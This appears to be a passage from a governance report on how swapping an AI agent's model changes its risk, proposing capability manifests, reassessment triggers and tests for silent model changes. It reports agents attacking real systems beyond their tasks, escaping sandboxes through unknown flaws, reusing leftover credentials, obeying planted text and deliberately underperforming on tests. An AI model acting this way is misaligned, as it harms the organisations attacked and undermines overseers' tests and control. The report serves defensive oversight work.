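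Infosecurity Magazine treats Anthropic's case as a different kind of failure from OpenAI's. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws, whereas Anthropic's models used fairly conventional techniques once the connection was open. An older model might therefore have done the same, but Anthropic's disclosure includes no comparison that would settle this. Three models were involved, which also suggests that the environment mattered more than any one of them.

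The models' behaviour still played a part, since a more cautious model might have noticed signs that its targets were real and stopped. But attacking a system that the instructions describe as simulated is weaker evidence of a bad propensity than attacking one that the model recognises as off limits. METR found that many of OpenAI's agents recognised that the system was off limits and joined in anyway.

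*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) compares the two companies' disclosures and warns against assuming a common technical cause. Both disclosures are preliminary accounts from organisations involved in the incidents, and neither shows how often such incidents happen. Siddik recommends listing every tool, credential and network route before a test, then checking that the routes behave as intended. That check would probably have found Anthropic's open connection whichever model was about to run, but it would have found the unknown flaws in OpenAI's sandbox only if the person or model doing the checking was skilled enough to discover them.

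| Case | Did the model change? | Did the boundary change? | What explains the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacktron's authorised test | Yes, from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | No reported change at the target; Claude's safeguards may have differed | Probably the model, helped by earlier work and human steering |
| OpenAI's long-horizon deployment | Yes, to a model built for long tasks | No reported change before the pause | Mainly the model's persistence and skill, together with longer sessions |
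| Hugging Face breach | Yes, a new research model led the attack | OpenAI fixed known flaws beforehand; production safeguards were absent | The model, missing safeguards and unknown flaws in combination |
| Anthropic's evaluations | Three models took part, with no before-and-after comparison | Yes, an error left the internet connection open | Mainly the misconfiguration |

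## Documents: what a capability manifest should record

An organisation that runs an AI agent may already have an inventory of its software, a list of the agent's permissions and the system card published by the model's developer. A reviewer can learn from these documents which model the agent uses and what the agent is allowed to access. None of them records how that model has behaved in this deployment, or which parts of the approval relied on that behaviour. A capability manifest must include this information, but many of its fields can come from published formats.

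### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components that a program depends on, so that users can check them for known vulnerabilities and licence restrictions. AI-BOMs and ML-BOMs extend the idea to models and the data behind them. *AgentRiskBOM*, by Srimonti Dutta and Akshata Kishore Moharir, adds a layer for agents and refers to the older documents instead of copying them. It sorts its fields into ten groups: the agent's identity and owner, the model, the prompts, the tools, memory and data, orchestration, autonomy and approvals, communication with other agents, audit logs, and the origin of the record itself.

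Dutta and Moharir filled in the AgentRiskBOM format for 13 open-source agents, and all 13 records fitted the schema. They also wrote 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories, such as leaks from an agent's memory. They checked whether a document contained the fields a reviewer would need to notice each kind of risk, but did not carry out any attacks. AgentRiskBOM had those fields for every category that applied to the agents, compared with 20.9% of categories for a document like an AI-BOM and 10.5% for one like an SBOM.

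Dutta and Moharir then scored each format on 16 kinds of information, giving one point for full coverage and half a point for partial. AgentRiskBOM scored 14, ML-BOMs 2.0, AI-BOMs 1.5 and SBOMs 1.0. But they chose the 16 kinds themselves, and the three older formats all score zero on 13 of them, including tool permissions and approval rules. The scores mainly confirm that the older formats were not designed for agents. None of the 16 kinds is a measurement of what the model can do, so a format could get a perfect score without including one.

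In a test of whether the format reveals changes, a comparison program found and correctly classified all 33 alterations to the records, which included adding a tool, removing an approval and changing the model provider. Software that compares structured fields should find every edit, so this result is reassuring only about changes that somebody records.

In a model swap, only the model group changes, which contains the provider, the model's name and version, how it is hosted, and a link to an AI-BOM or ML-BOM. If the company with the code agent replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5, the comparison would show the new version but not that the new model had been far better at writing exploits in Anthropic's tests. AgentRiskBOM also gives each agent a risk score based on its autonomy, most powerful tool, data sensitivity, external exposure, memory persistence, and governance weaknesses. The model is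 not among these six inputs, so the swap would not change the score. A reviewer who reviewed changes in order of their effect on the score would therefore look at the new model last.

*AgentRiskBOM* defends this division of labour on the grounds that a benchmark measures behaviour under selected conditions, while a bill of materials describes a configuration, which is what a team needs when deciding whether to connect an agent to its systems. That is reasonable when the question is whether a set of permissions is too broad. When the model changes, the team needs both the description and the test results. It can't apply a test result without knowing which configuration produced it, and it can't tell from the configuration alone which exposure paths are feasible. A capability manifest can link to an AgentRiskBOM record for the authority envelope and add the measurements.

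### Binding a record to the running agent

A record helps only while it matches the agent that is running. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, uses hashes to stop agents from acquiring tools unnoticed. A *hash* is a short fingerprint computed from a file or a list, and even a tiny change to the input almost always changes it. Each agent has a certificate with a hash that covers the identifiers, versions, code and permissions of its approved tools. When the agent requests a credential, a verifier recomputes the hash from the agent's current tools and refuses the request if the hashes differ. If somebody gave the code agent a web browser after its approval, it would get no more credentials until a responsible person approved the new set of tools.

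The certificate records the model's provider, name and version in a separate field, which this hash does not cover. In one of Zhou's tests, the certificate named Claude Sonnet 4 but the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the check detected the mismatch. Zhou requires that any change of model or tools invalidate the agent's credentials until a person or organisation reauthorises the agent. AgentRiskBOM's comparison program only reports such a change.

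Surapani and colleagues suggest, as a direction for research, a broader version that would bind credentials to the system prompt, the model identifier, the list of tools and the state of the agent's memory. If an agent keeps notes between sessions, its memory changes constantly, so a strict version would keep revoking its credentials. Zhou leaves memory out of the hash for everyday use, but then a new model can inherit the old one's notes or credentials without any check failing. OpenAI's agents used leftover notes or credentials of this kind in July 2026. A workable compromise is to leave memory out of the daily check and record, at each model swap, whether the new model starts with the old one's notes.

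Comparing two hashes shows whether the inputs differ, but not the size or direction of the difference. Correcting a spelling mistake in a tool's description changes the hash as thoroughly as replacing the tool with one that can delete the repository. Checking the model's version has the same limitation. Moves from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 and from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra would each appear as one mismatch, although unrequested attacks in AISI's simulations fell sharply in the first case and rose sharply in the second. A monitor for composition drift like Campbell's would also have this limitation.

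A match can also be misleading, because a deployer without access to a closed model's weights can check only the name that the provider gives it. Zhou accepts that a provider could change the model but keep its description, which a deployer could notice only by testing the model's outputs. Zhou also points out that a list of tools gives little information about an agent that can run code, whose capabilities are "formally declared yet semantically unbounded". Zhou's "capability envelope" covers the model's identity, tools and permissions, so it is closer to what this report calls an authority envelope.

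### Which model is running, and under what conditions

A manifest should first record the exact model snapshot, because results for one version may not apply to another with the same name. For example, only the later of AISI's two checkpoints of Mythos Preview finished the simulated industrial system. The manifest should also record the *serving route*, meaning the service that connects the agent to the model, and any software in between that can send a request to a different model.

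A capability manifest should record how requests are routed between models, as well as the model's name. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, and Fable 5's filters send cybersecurity work to Opus 4.8. A manifest that listed only "Fable 5" would omit Opus 4.8 and the filters that send work to it.

For the code agent, this omission could lead a company to the wrong conclusion about path B. The company might treat Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 as equivalent because they score about the same on openly offensive tasks. But if the filters misclassified the use of a logged credential as maintenance, the request would stay with the model that Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5 instead of passing to Opus 4.8. AISI did not include Fable 5 in its simulations of unrequested attacks. For requests that the filters miss, Mythos 5's high attack rate is probably a better guide to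 Fable 5's behavior than Opus 4.8's much lower rate. Anthropic could also change the filters or the fallback model without changing the name Fable 5.

The manifest should therefore list the safeguards separately from the model, give a version or date for each, and state whether anyone has confirmed that they work. *AgentStripes* (2026), a method for rating agents, rates each mechanism from 0 to 3 and separately rates the evidence for it from E0 to E5b. A strong safeguard that exists only in a description gets a 3 for its mechanism but E1 for its evidence. If a framework offers a safeguard but the release does not enable it, the mechanism rating is at most 1.

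*AgentStripes* applies the same limit to rules that exist only in an agent's prompt. One added line about scope prevented most of Astra's serious attacks in AISI's test, but such a line works only if the model follows it, and a different model might not. A capability manifest should therefore list prompt rules with the assumptions about the model, and list network rules and approval steps outside the model with the safeguards.

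The remaining conditions are the reasoning budget, the context length, the limit on turns and the version of the harness. The experiments by AISI and by Li and colleagues showed how much budgets and harnesses can matter. The harness version also identifies standard messages, such as the automatic reply that Astra treated as permission. AgentRiskBOM has a field for the maximum number of steps but none for the reasoning budget.

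### Evidence about the model

*AgentHub* (2025), which describes a prototype registry for agents, comes closest to a published format for test results. The registry keeps evidence in separate records, each tied to one version of an agent. A record includes the method and harness version, the inputs (such as the configuration, random seeds and environment), and outputs that cannot be altered later. The main manifest lists the kinds of evidence users should expect and how to judge whether it is still fresh. If a deployer treats a model swap as a new version, that version starts with no evidence, so nobody can carry over the old model's results by accident.

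AgentHub's evidence supports claims that an agent can do something. A capability manifest also has to support claims that a model can't or won't do something, which is harder. One successful run shows that a model can complete path B, but if the model fails all 100 independent runs, its true success rate could still be about 3%. The manifest should therefore record the number of runs and an interval for the success rate with every result.

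Results on ability, propensity and resistance should have separate entries, because different mistakes affect them:

- **Ability** results are too low if the model refused, gave up early or deliberately did badly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of developers' practices by an industry association, recommends checking low scores for refusals and deliberate underperformance. The manifest should therefore record how many runs ended in a refusal or an early stop.
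- **Propensity** results can be too low or too high if the model recognises the test. The entry should include how often it did so, as far as its written reasoning reveals this.
- **Resistance** results depend on the attacker. The entry should state whether the attacker could revise the planted text after a failure, since in *IterInject* revision raised the success rates sharply.

Each entry also needs a date, because attack methods improve and a public test can end up in the training data of the next model. The count should come from the systems the agent acted on. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for planning agent deployments, distinguishes an agent's account of an action from the authoritative record of its execution. If the code agent reports that it ignored the credential, the testers should confirm this in the service's login records.

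The manifest should also list what nobody has tested. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether a risk is missing because it doesn't exist or because nobody tested for it. The attack graph of an untested model has the same problem. AgentRiskBOM lets its users mark a field as unknown, not applicable or inherited from another document. A capability manifest needs "unknown" more than any other entry, and an approver should treat an unknown attack path as feasible until somebody tests it.

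None of these formats has a field for the most important entry, a list of the exposure paths that the approver judged infeasible, with the assumption about the model behind each judgement. AI-GRACE partly addresses this by linking approvals and control tests to the requirements they support, but it doesn't link approvals to assumptions about the model. If a tool strips every credential from the logs, path B is closed whichever model runs, and the manifest can name the tool. If the approver is instead relying on the model not to use credentials, the manifest has to record that assumption, because it may not hold for a replacement model.

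Finally, a manifest needs an owner, an expiry date and a fallback. The owner is the person who must decide what to do when the model changes. The expiry date limits how long old results can support an approval. The fallback is what the company does if the evidence lapses, such as returning to the old snapshot or removing a permission. Returning to the old snapshot works only while the provider still serves it, so a company that names this fallback should also name another.

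A signature and a trusted timestamp could show that the company had its results before it approved the swap. *NovaFabric* (2026) proposes four levels for records of agent runs, from a structured file to a sealed one in a public log that nobody can rewrite. A timestamp appears at the third level. The proposal has not been validated and has no known users yet. For most companies, an ordinary version history would probably be enough.

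### A manifest for the old model

This manifest describes the code agent before the model swap. The test results are invented and are consistent with the invented probabilities used earlier for the old model. Intervals are at the 95% level.

| Field | Entry for the old model | Source of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Model and route | Snapshot of 10 February 2026 from the provider's own service; no alias; no other model takes over | Provider, version and hosting from *AgentRiskBOM* and Zhou; routing proposed here |
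| Conditions | Harness 3.2; 50 turns; 200,000 tokens of context; medium reasoning; no memory between sessions | Harness version from *AgentHub*; turns and memory from *AgentRiskBOM*; the rest proposed here |
| Safeguards | Provider's standard filters as of February 2026; a person approves every public post | Approvals from *AgentRiskBOM*; filter version proposed here |
| Ability, path B | Told to use a logged credential, the model reached private data in 10 of 200 runs (5%; interval 3% to 9%); 2 March 2026 | Method and inputs from *AgentHub*; interval and type of result proposed here |
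| Propensity, path B | In 300 ordinary repairs with a working credential in the log, it tried the credential in 6 (2%; interval 1% to 4%) and reached private data in none (upper limit 1%); 3 March 2026 | As above |
| Resistance, path A | It obeyed planted text and tried to post private code in 54 of 200 runs (27%; interval 21% to 34%); fixed attacks; 4 March 2026 | As above |
| No test yet | Sessions longer than 50 turns; attackers who revise their text; flaws in the registry software | "Unknown" from *AgentRiskBOM*; list proposed here |
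| Paths judged infeasible | B, because the model rarely tries a logged credential and usually fails when it does; C, because the developer's tests suggest that it can't exploit unknown flaws | Proposed here |
| Owner, expiry, fallback | Head of build systems; six months after the tests or at any change of model; then no access to build logs | Owner from *AgentRiskBOM*; freshness from *AgentHub*; fallback proposed here |

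Path A's entry in the manifest differs from the other two. The old model obeyed planted text in more than a quarter of runs, so the approver did not rely on its resistance and required a person to check every post. If a new model did much better, the company might want to drop that check. The approval would then depend on the model's low rate of obedience, and the owner would have to add that assumption to the list.

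On path B, the two measured rates give a more precise estimate than the complete runs. Multiplying 2% by 5% gives 0.1% per session, while 300 runs without a success can't rule out a rate of 1%. But multiplying them assumes that the model succeeds as often when it acts unasked as when testers tell it to try. A model that uses a credential unasked may do so mainly when the right service is obvious, and would then succeed more than 5% of the time.

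Whether path B is infeasible depends on how often the log contains a working credential. If the model succeeds in 1% of the sessions where it does, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent sessions of this kind is 18%. To show with 95% confidence that the chance over 20 sessions is below 1%, the company would need about 6,000 test runs without a success. A tool that strips credentials from the logs would probably cost less than those runs, and it would still work after the next model swap.

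When the company replaces the model, the permissions in its records stay the same, but all three sets of test results are for the old model. The approval of path B then rests on an assumption that no evidence supports. The developer's results for the old model no longer support the assumption on path C either, so the owner has to look for the developer's results for the new model.

### Developers' cards, stale records and attackers

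System cards are the easiest evidence to get about a new model, but they don't cover the deployer's setting. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers' capability assessments focus on severe harms, such as help with biological weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks and autonomous AI research. Developers are unlikely to measure how often their models use a credential from a particular company's build log.

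Deployers also can't rely on the common developer argument that a new model is acceptable because it is less capable than an earlier one that was safe enough to release. That argument makes sense when the danger is that the model helps somebody build a weapon, but it fails on path A, where a less capable model may be easier to mislead. The Frontier Model Forum adds that models with similar general scores can still differ in narrow skills.

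The objection limits what a company can conclude from a card. If the card shows a large gain in exploiting software, the company has good reason to reopen path C and test path B again. If it shows no gain, path B is still untested in the company's harness. A small company that can't afford hundreds of test runs can leave the entry as "unknown" and remove the permission or add an approval step. Even without test results, the manifest would then lead to a safer decision than approving the model on an unwritten assumption.

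Manifests also become outdated as people replace models, change harnesses and add tools. The system cards of Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 appeared eight weeks apart, so a company that always used the newest model could need new tests several times a year. *AgentRiskBOM* depends on accurate declarations, and incomplete records can hide a risk. An outdated manifest may be worse than none if a reviewer sees its tables of results and assumes somebody has checked the current model.

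Software can keep part of the record current by reading the model identifier, tools and harness version whenever the agent starts and comparing them with the manifest. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools and weekly updates would need about 520 certificate operations a year, each taking less than a tenth of a millisecond. The tests take the most work, and no program can decide which of them still apply. The safest default is for test results to expire as soon as the model identifier changes. The owner can then restore an old result only by writing down why it still holds.

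A third objection is that an attacker could use the manifest to find weaknesses. Anyone who read the example above would learn that planted text works more than a quarter of the time, that the build logs may contain credentials, and that nobody has tested the registry. Hiding the model's name would help little, because an outsider can often buy access to the same model and measure its resistance to planted text. The details of the company's own systems are much more useful to an attacker, so the company should protect them as it would a security test report.

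Customers or partners may still want assurance that a manifest exists. Zhou describes a cryptographic method that lets an agent prove its model is on an approved list without revealing which model it is. Checking a proof took 13.8 milliseconds, compared with about 0.1 for an ordinary certificate. A proof would confirm that the model is approved, but an outsider would still have to trust the company's judgement of the exposure paths.

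The company should also keep the manifest where the agent's credentials don't give it access. Development teams often store documents next to the code they describe, and the code agent can read the whole repository. If the manifest were there, the agent would find a description of path B and learn that credentials sometimes appear in the logs. It would also learn how testers set up their trials, which could help it recognise the next one and make the new results less reliable.

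## Rules and audits: which changes should trigger reassessment

If test results expire whenever the model identifier changes, a company has to retest its agent after every update, however small. Regulators of medical devices, cloud services and other products faced a similar choice long before AI agents existed, because makers keep changing products after approval. Each regime has its own criteria for which changes need a new review. Few of these regimes apply directly to the code agent, but their criteria can be applied to a model swap that leaves permissions unchanged.

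### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and critical infrastructure. The provider, usually the company that puts the system on the market, must show in a *conformity assessment* that the system meets them. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a *substantial modification* as a later change that was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, requires a new conformity assessment after any such modification.

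Replacing the code agent's model would not trigger this rule, because maintaining an ordinary company's code is not a high-risk use. The rule could apply to an agent that ranks job applicants. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) considers a retailer that uses such a system. The vendor replaces the system's general-purpose model with a newer version, which significantly changes the system's accuracy. Schnurr leaves open whether this is a substantial modification, since that depends partly on whether the initial assessment anticipated the update. When he wrote in June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on the question.

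The definition doesn't mention permissions, so the vendor can't argue that keeping the same access means nothing has changed. The high-risk requirements cover accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. If the new model follows instructions hidden in a CV more readily than the old one did, the replacement may well affect compliance.

The Act is less clear about how much the vendor must know before the rule applies. Article 3 refers to a change by which compliance "is affected", but the European Commission's *Recital 128* page refers to any change that "may affect" it, such as a new operating system. Installing an untested model could be enough under the recital's wording, while under the article's wording someone would have to test the model first to find out whether the rule applies. A vendor could defend the narrower reading, because a recital explains a law and can't override its articles.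 For a company that wants to avoid harm, the recital's wording is the better guide, because nobody knows whether an untested model has affected compliance.

A vendor can also avoid a new assessment by including future model updates in the first one. Schnurr describes the breadth of that first assessment as a strategic choice. For systems that learn in use, he notes that later changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. Planned model updates need similar limits, or a sentence such as "we may update the model" could cover any model. If the retailer, rather than the vendor, replaces the model and the modification is substantial, the retailer becomes the system's provider and takes on the duties of that role.

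Schnurr's hospital example shows how a change can affect a system that nobody modified. One system estimates each patient's surgical risk, and another uses the estimate to decide when to raise an alarm after the operation. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients, but the second was validated on the old estimates and may now perform worse. Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification. The code agent could cause the same problem if a second agent automatically released every branch that the code agent marked as tested. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission's draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems treat linked agents that serve a high-risk purpose as a single system. A company could sensibly treat linked agents the same way when it decides what to retest.

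The Blue Guide, the European Commission's general guide to EU product rules, allows a manufacturer to skip tests on aspects that a modification does not affect. Under the same approach, the company with the code agent could swap its model without retesting the tool that strips credentials from logs, provided the tool works independently of the model.

The other rule is the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements. Schnurr reports that the criteria in the draft guidance on software updates include whether an update enables new attack scenarios and whether it changes the likelihood of known risks. The second criterion describes capability drift almost exactly, since a model swap can make path B more likely without adding any permissions. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announced the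 final, non-binding guidance in July 2026. A company that only uses the code agent internally would not be covered, because it isn't selling a product, but it can apply the same criteria.

### Changes approved in advance by the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices get some changes approved in advance. The maker submits a *predetermined change control plan* with its application to sell the device. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each. Other changes can still need a new application, and the guidance covers when they do (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA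 Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

The FDA's rules wouldn't apply to the code agent because it isn't a medical device. For a device built on a language model, the outcome would depend on the plan. A maker can easily describe retraining a model on newer scans from the same type of scanner, but it is much harder to describe a replacement model that another company hasn't built yet. The maker might define the replacement by the tests it must pass, but it is uncertain whether the FDA would accept such an open-ended description.

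Even without the legal framework, a deployer can choose its tests and limits before the new model arrives. A team that has already seen the new model write better code will be tempted to choose a lenient security test. If the team set its limits months earlier, it has to explain why it wants to change them.

### Significant changes in US federal systems

Under the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a senior official authorises a system to operate and can renew the authorisation on a schedule or in response to an event. FedRAMP, which certifies cloud services for federal agencies, follows NIST in defining a significant change as one "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system".

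Under this definition, the official judges whether a change is likely to affect security and doesn't need proof that it has. If a federal agency ran the code agent and replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5, the rise from 9% to 52% in Anthropic's Firefox test would be a strong reason to call the change significant. The definition doesn't settle whether a small update with no published test results is significant. NIST also counts new information about threats and vulnerabilities as a possible reason for reauthorisation, so a review can be necessary even when the system hasn't changed.

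Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* rules, the cloud provider first checks whether a change would move the service to a different certification class. A move to a different class requires a new assessment. Otherwise, the provider decides whether the change is routine and recurring, then whether it is transformative, and treats anything left over as adaptive. According to the National Law Review, a transformative change adds, replaces or removes major components, while an adaptive change adjusts existing ones.

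FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications*, an earlier version of the rules, set different requirements for each type of change. Routine recurring changes needed no formal notice. Providers had to report adaptive changes within ten business days after finishing them, with a summary of any new risks. They were supposed to involve an independent assessor for transformative changes.

After a model swap, a cloud provider could argue for any of the three labels: the model is a major component, the model is an adjustable part of an existing feature, or, if the provider updates the model every month, the swap is routine. The first argument is the strongest for an agent, because the model makes nearly all of the agent's choices. The rule would then apply even if the agent's permissions stayed the same. But the provider chooses the label, and its customers may never hear about a swap it considers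 routine.

### When developers evaluate again

Developers of the most capable models have their own rules for re-evaluating them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of 12 developers and finds that nine specify when or how often to evaluate. Evaluations typically take place during training, before deployment and after it.

Developers use different triggers for reassessment. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since replaced, committed Anthropic to a comprehensive assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed. It defined this as a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. Six months of accumulated progress in fine-tuning and elicitation was a separate trigger. The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework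 covers new frontier models, smaller updates that bring unexpectedly large gains, and changes in deployment conditions that make earlier reports inapplicable.

These triggers apply when a developer decides to build or release a model. They don't require any developer to run an evaluation when a company moves its code agent from one released model to another. The developer's assessment before release focuses on severe risks, so a model can stay below every threshold and still be far more likely than its predecessor to use a credential it finds in a log.

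The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models has broader triggers. Developers that sign it must update their risk reports if a model's capabilities, propensities or affordances change materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power at run time. Serious incidents involving the model or a similar one can also require an update. These triggers match the ways a deployment can change, but they still apply to the developer, not the company that uses the model.

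In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised one of its two risk ratings from "very low" to "low", according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). The rating covers models that tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions, among other relatively small hazards. To explain the change, Anthropic cited recent security incidents involving its models, including the tests in which three of them attacked real organisations.

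The report also described two unreleased successors to Mythos 5, and Anthropic's staff already used the more capable one heavily. New models might have contributed to the higher rating, although incidents were the stated reason. The ratings are words rather than numbers, so they don't show how much more likely tampering has become.

When the incidents became public, a company whose agent ran on one of the models involved had less reason to trust that model, even though the model and the agent's permissions and network rules had not changed. The AI Act's definition of a substantial modification would not cover this case, because it requires a change to the system. NIST's event-driven approach could cover it, since the incidents are new information about a threat.

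### Changes the deployer did not make

A company can apply these rules only to changes it knows about. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, explains in *Silent model version, prompt, and deployment drift* that providers may retrain a model, change its hidden instructions or alter default settings without telling customers. It recommends recording and fixing an explicit model version, a practice called *pinning*, and validating the system again after material changes.

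Pinning a snapshot solves the alias problem if the provider keeps the snapshot unchanged. It may not protect against a new default for the reasoning budget or a new filter in front of the model. Providers also retire old snapshots, and customers then have to move whether or not they have finished testing. With a pin, they can at least see the move coming and have a date to plan for.

Some changes affect only part of the traffic. Schnurr describes how providers test a new version inside an existing product by randomly sending some users' requests to it, sometimes after the users opt in. If a company's agent ran in such a product, some sessions could use the new model and others the old one. The company's logs would be hard to interpret unless they recorded which model answered each request.

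Fallback routing also changes which model answers a request, by design. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that when a request to Opus 5 triggers a classifier for forbidden security work, Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happens automatically in Claude.ai, Claude Code and Claude Cowork. A company that calls Opus 5 from its own harness should find out what happens to its blocked requests, because they might fail or go to another model.

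Suppose the company runs its code agent in Claude Code and has just upgraded to Opus 5. The new model now handles most of the work, but the requests that look most like attacks still go to the older model, Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 is much worse at writing exploits, so this routing should reduce the risk on path C. However, Opus 4.8 attempted unrequested attacks in 8% of AISI's simulated runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5. The 8% can't be applied directly, because those tests had the classifiers off and didn't involve a handover between models. The results are still a reason for the company to test the two models together, including in sessions where one starts a task and the other continues it.

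Averaging the two models' results by their share of the traffic would be a mistake, because the requests sent to each model aren't a random sample. If Opus 4.8 receives only one request in 200, its results barely affect the average. Yet those requests may include most of the steps that matter to an exposure path, while the other 199 consist of reading files and repairing tests.

### How to detect a changed model

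A deployer can look for silent changes with a *probe set*, a fixed collection of prompts that it sends at regular intervals with the same settings. It can score the answers and compare pass rates between rounds. Comparing the answers word for word would cause constant false alarms, since most models choose partly at random among likely next words. With 200 prompts and a pass rate near 90%, random variation alone can produce a difference of up to about 6 percentage points between two rounds, so a larger difference suggests that something has changed.

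Chen, Zaharia and Zou applied this approach to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, little better than guessing, while GPT-3.5 improved greatly on the same task. On questions that required combining several facts, GPT-4 improved and GPT-3.5 got worse.

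The fall from 84% to 51% doesn't prove that GPT-4 had lost any mathematical ability. Chen and colleagues attribute part of it to the June version being less responsive to a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning. A probe set detects a change in behaviour under particular instructions, and the deployer needs further tests to find the cause. The mixed results also show that a probe set with only one type of task could easily mislead the deployer.

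Pass rates also discard most of the information in an answer. Two models can both answer a question correctly but phrase the answer differently. A *two-sample test* uses the full text to ask whether two collections of answers could have come from the same source. The deployer collects several answers to each prompt on the day it approves the model and a new set later. It then measures how similar the answers are within each set and between the sets, using a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

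MMD² = (average similarity within the old set) + (average similarity within the new set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

If the average similarity is 0.80 within the old set, 0.78 within the new one and 0.79 between them, the result is 0.80 + 0.78 − (2 × 0.79) = 0. Answers from different sets then differ no more, on average, than answers from the same set. If the similarity between the sets falls to 0.70, the result is 0.18. To check whether 0.18 could be due to chance, the deployer shuffles the answers to each prompt between the two sets and recalculates, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than ten of the thousand shuffles give a value of 0.18 or more, an unchanged model would produce such a difference less than about 1% of the time.

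Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed tests of this type in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). They altered models in several ways, including compressing them to make them cheaper to run. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the best test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's open Llama models in the summer of 2024. The answers from 11 of them followed a different distribution from those of the weights Meta had released.

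That comparison was possible because anyone can run Meta's weights. With a closed model such as Opus 5, a customer can compare the service only with samples of its earlier output, so the customer has to collect them in advance. The test also can't distinguish a compressed model from a more dangerous one, so a detected difference may be harmless.

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied providers that deliberately substitute a cheaper model. They found that subtle changes, such as compression, are hard to detect from the text of answers alone, as are substitutions that affect only some requests. Detection is easier with access to the probabilities the model assigns to each word, but many providers don't offer it. Cai and colleagues therefore also consider secure hardware that could confirm which model is running.

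Mixed traffic makes a model change harder to detect. If 5% of requests go to the new model, the difference in average pass rates is one twentieth of what it would be if all of them did. The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so the deployer needs about 400 times as many. A monthly probe of a few hundred prompts would probably miss a new version that a provider is testing on a small share of its customers.

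Testing too often creates the opposite problem, too many false alarms. If a company runs a test with a 5% false alarm rate every day, it should expect about 18 false alarms a year even if the model never changes. Staff would soon ignore them. A false alarm rate of 0.1% would reduce that to about one every three years, but the test would need more samples to keep the same power.

A detection test also provides little evidence about rare or forbidden actions. Suppose a silent update makes the code agent try logged credentials in one session in 20, up from one in 1,000. Its answers to harmless questions might not change. Harmless questions also never trigger the classifiers in front of Opus 5, so they never reach the fallback model, and replacing that model would not affect the test results. The company should therefore include in the test some realistic sessions with a dummy credential in the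 log, and some requests that it expects the classifiers to block.

### A graded list of triggers

A company that runs agents needs a wider set of triggers than any of these regimes provides, with a response that fits each change. The following proposed list is based on the evidence about model changes. It assumes the manifest identifies the approval's assumptions about the model, so that staff can find the ones a change affects.

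| Change | Reason to reassess | Proportionate response |
|---|---|---|
| New model family or developer | Ability, propensity and resistance can all change, in different directions | Retest every assumption about the model before giving it real credentials |
| Fine-tuning | Training changes the weights that produce refusals as well as those that produce skill | Retest propensity and resistance in full, and ability in areas related to the training |
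| New snapshot in the same family | Most updates may be small, but the version number doesn't show which ones | Run the probe set and a short test of each path judged infeasible; retest fully if either exceeds a limit set in advance |
| Changed safeguards or fallback model | A path may have been closed only because a filter stopped it | Retest the paths that relied on the filter, and confirm where blocked requests go |
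| Larger reasoning budget or context | The model can complete longer chains and keep trying after a refusal | Repeat the ability and propensity tests at the new limit |
| Much lower price or higher speed | The same model may make many more attempts | Recalculate the chance over the new number of attempts, or cap the attempts |
| New public evidence about a model already in use | An assumption may be wrong even though the deployment is unchanged | Compare the evidence with the manifest within days; test or restrict any affected path |
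| Learning during deployment | The model moves away from the tested version without any release | Retest after a set amount of learning, and stop the learning if behaviour moves beyond a limit |

A new snapshot is the hardest change to grade. Treating every snapshot as a new family would be safest, but many updates will have almost no effect on the agent's exposure paths. However, an update that raised the attack rate by as much as it fell from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 would be an emergency. A short test can detect a rise that large, because a model that attacks 60% of the time would almost certainly attack several times in even 20 runs. The same test would probably miss a rise from 0.1% to 2%, so a path that could cause severe harm needs the longer test even after a minor update.

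Fine-tuning ranks high among the changes that should trigger reassessment because even harmless training data can make a model less safe. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that a model's safety training and its other skills are stored in the same weights, with no barrier between them. If the company trains the code agent's model on its own repair logs, the model could unintentionally become less inclined to refuse. A customer may also fine-tune a model and keep its old name in the configuration, so checking only the name would miss the change.

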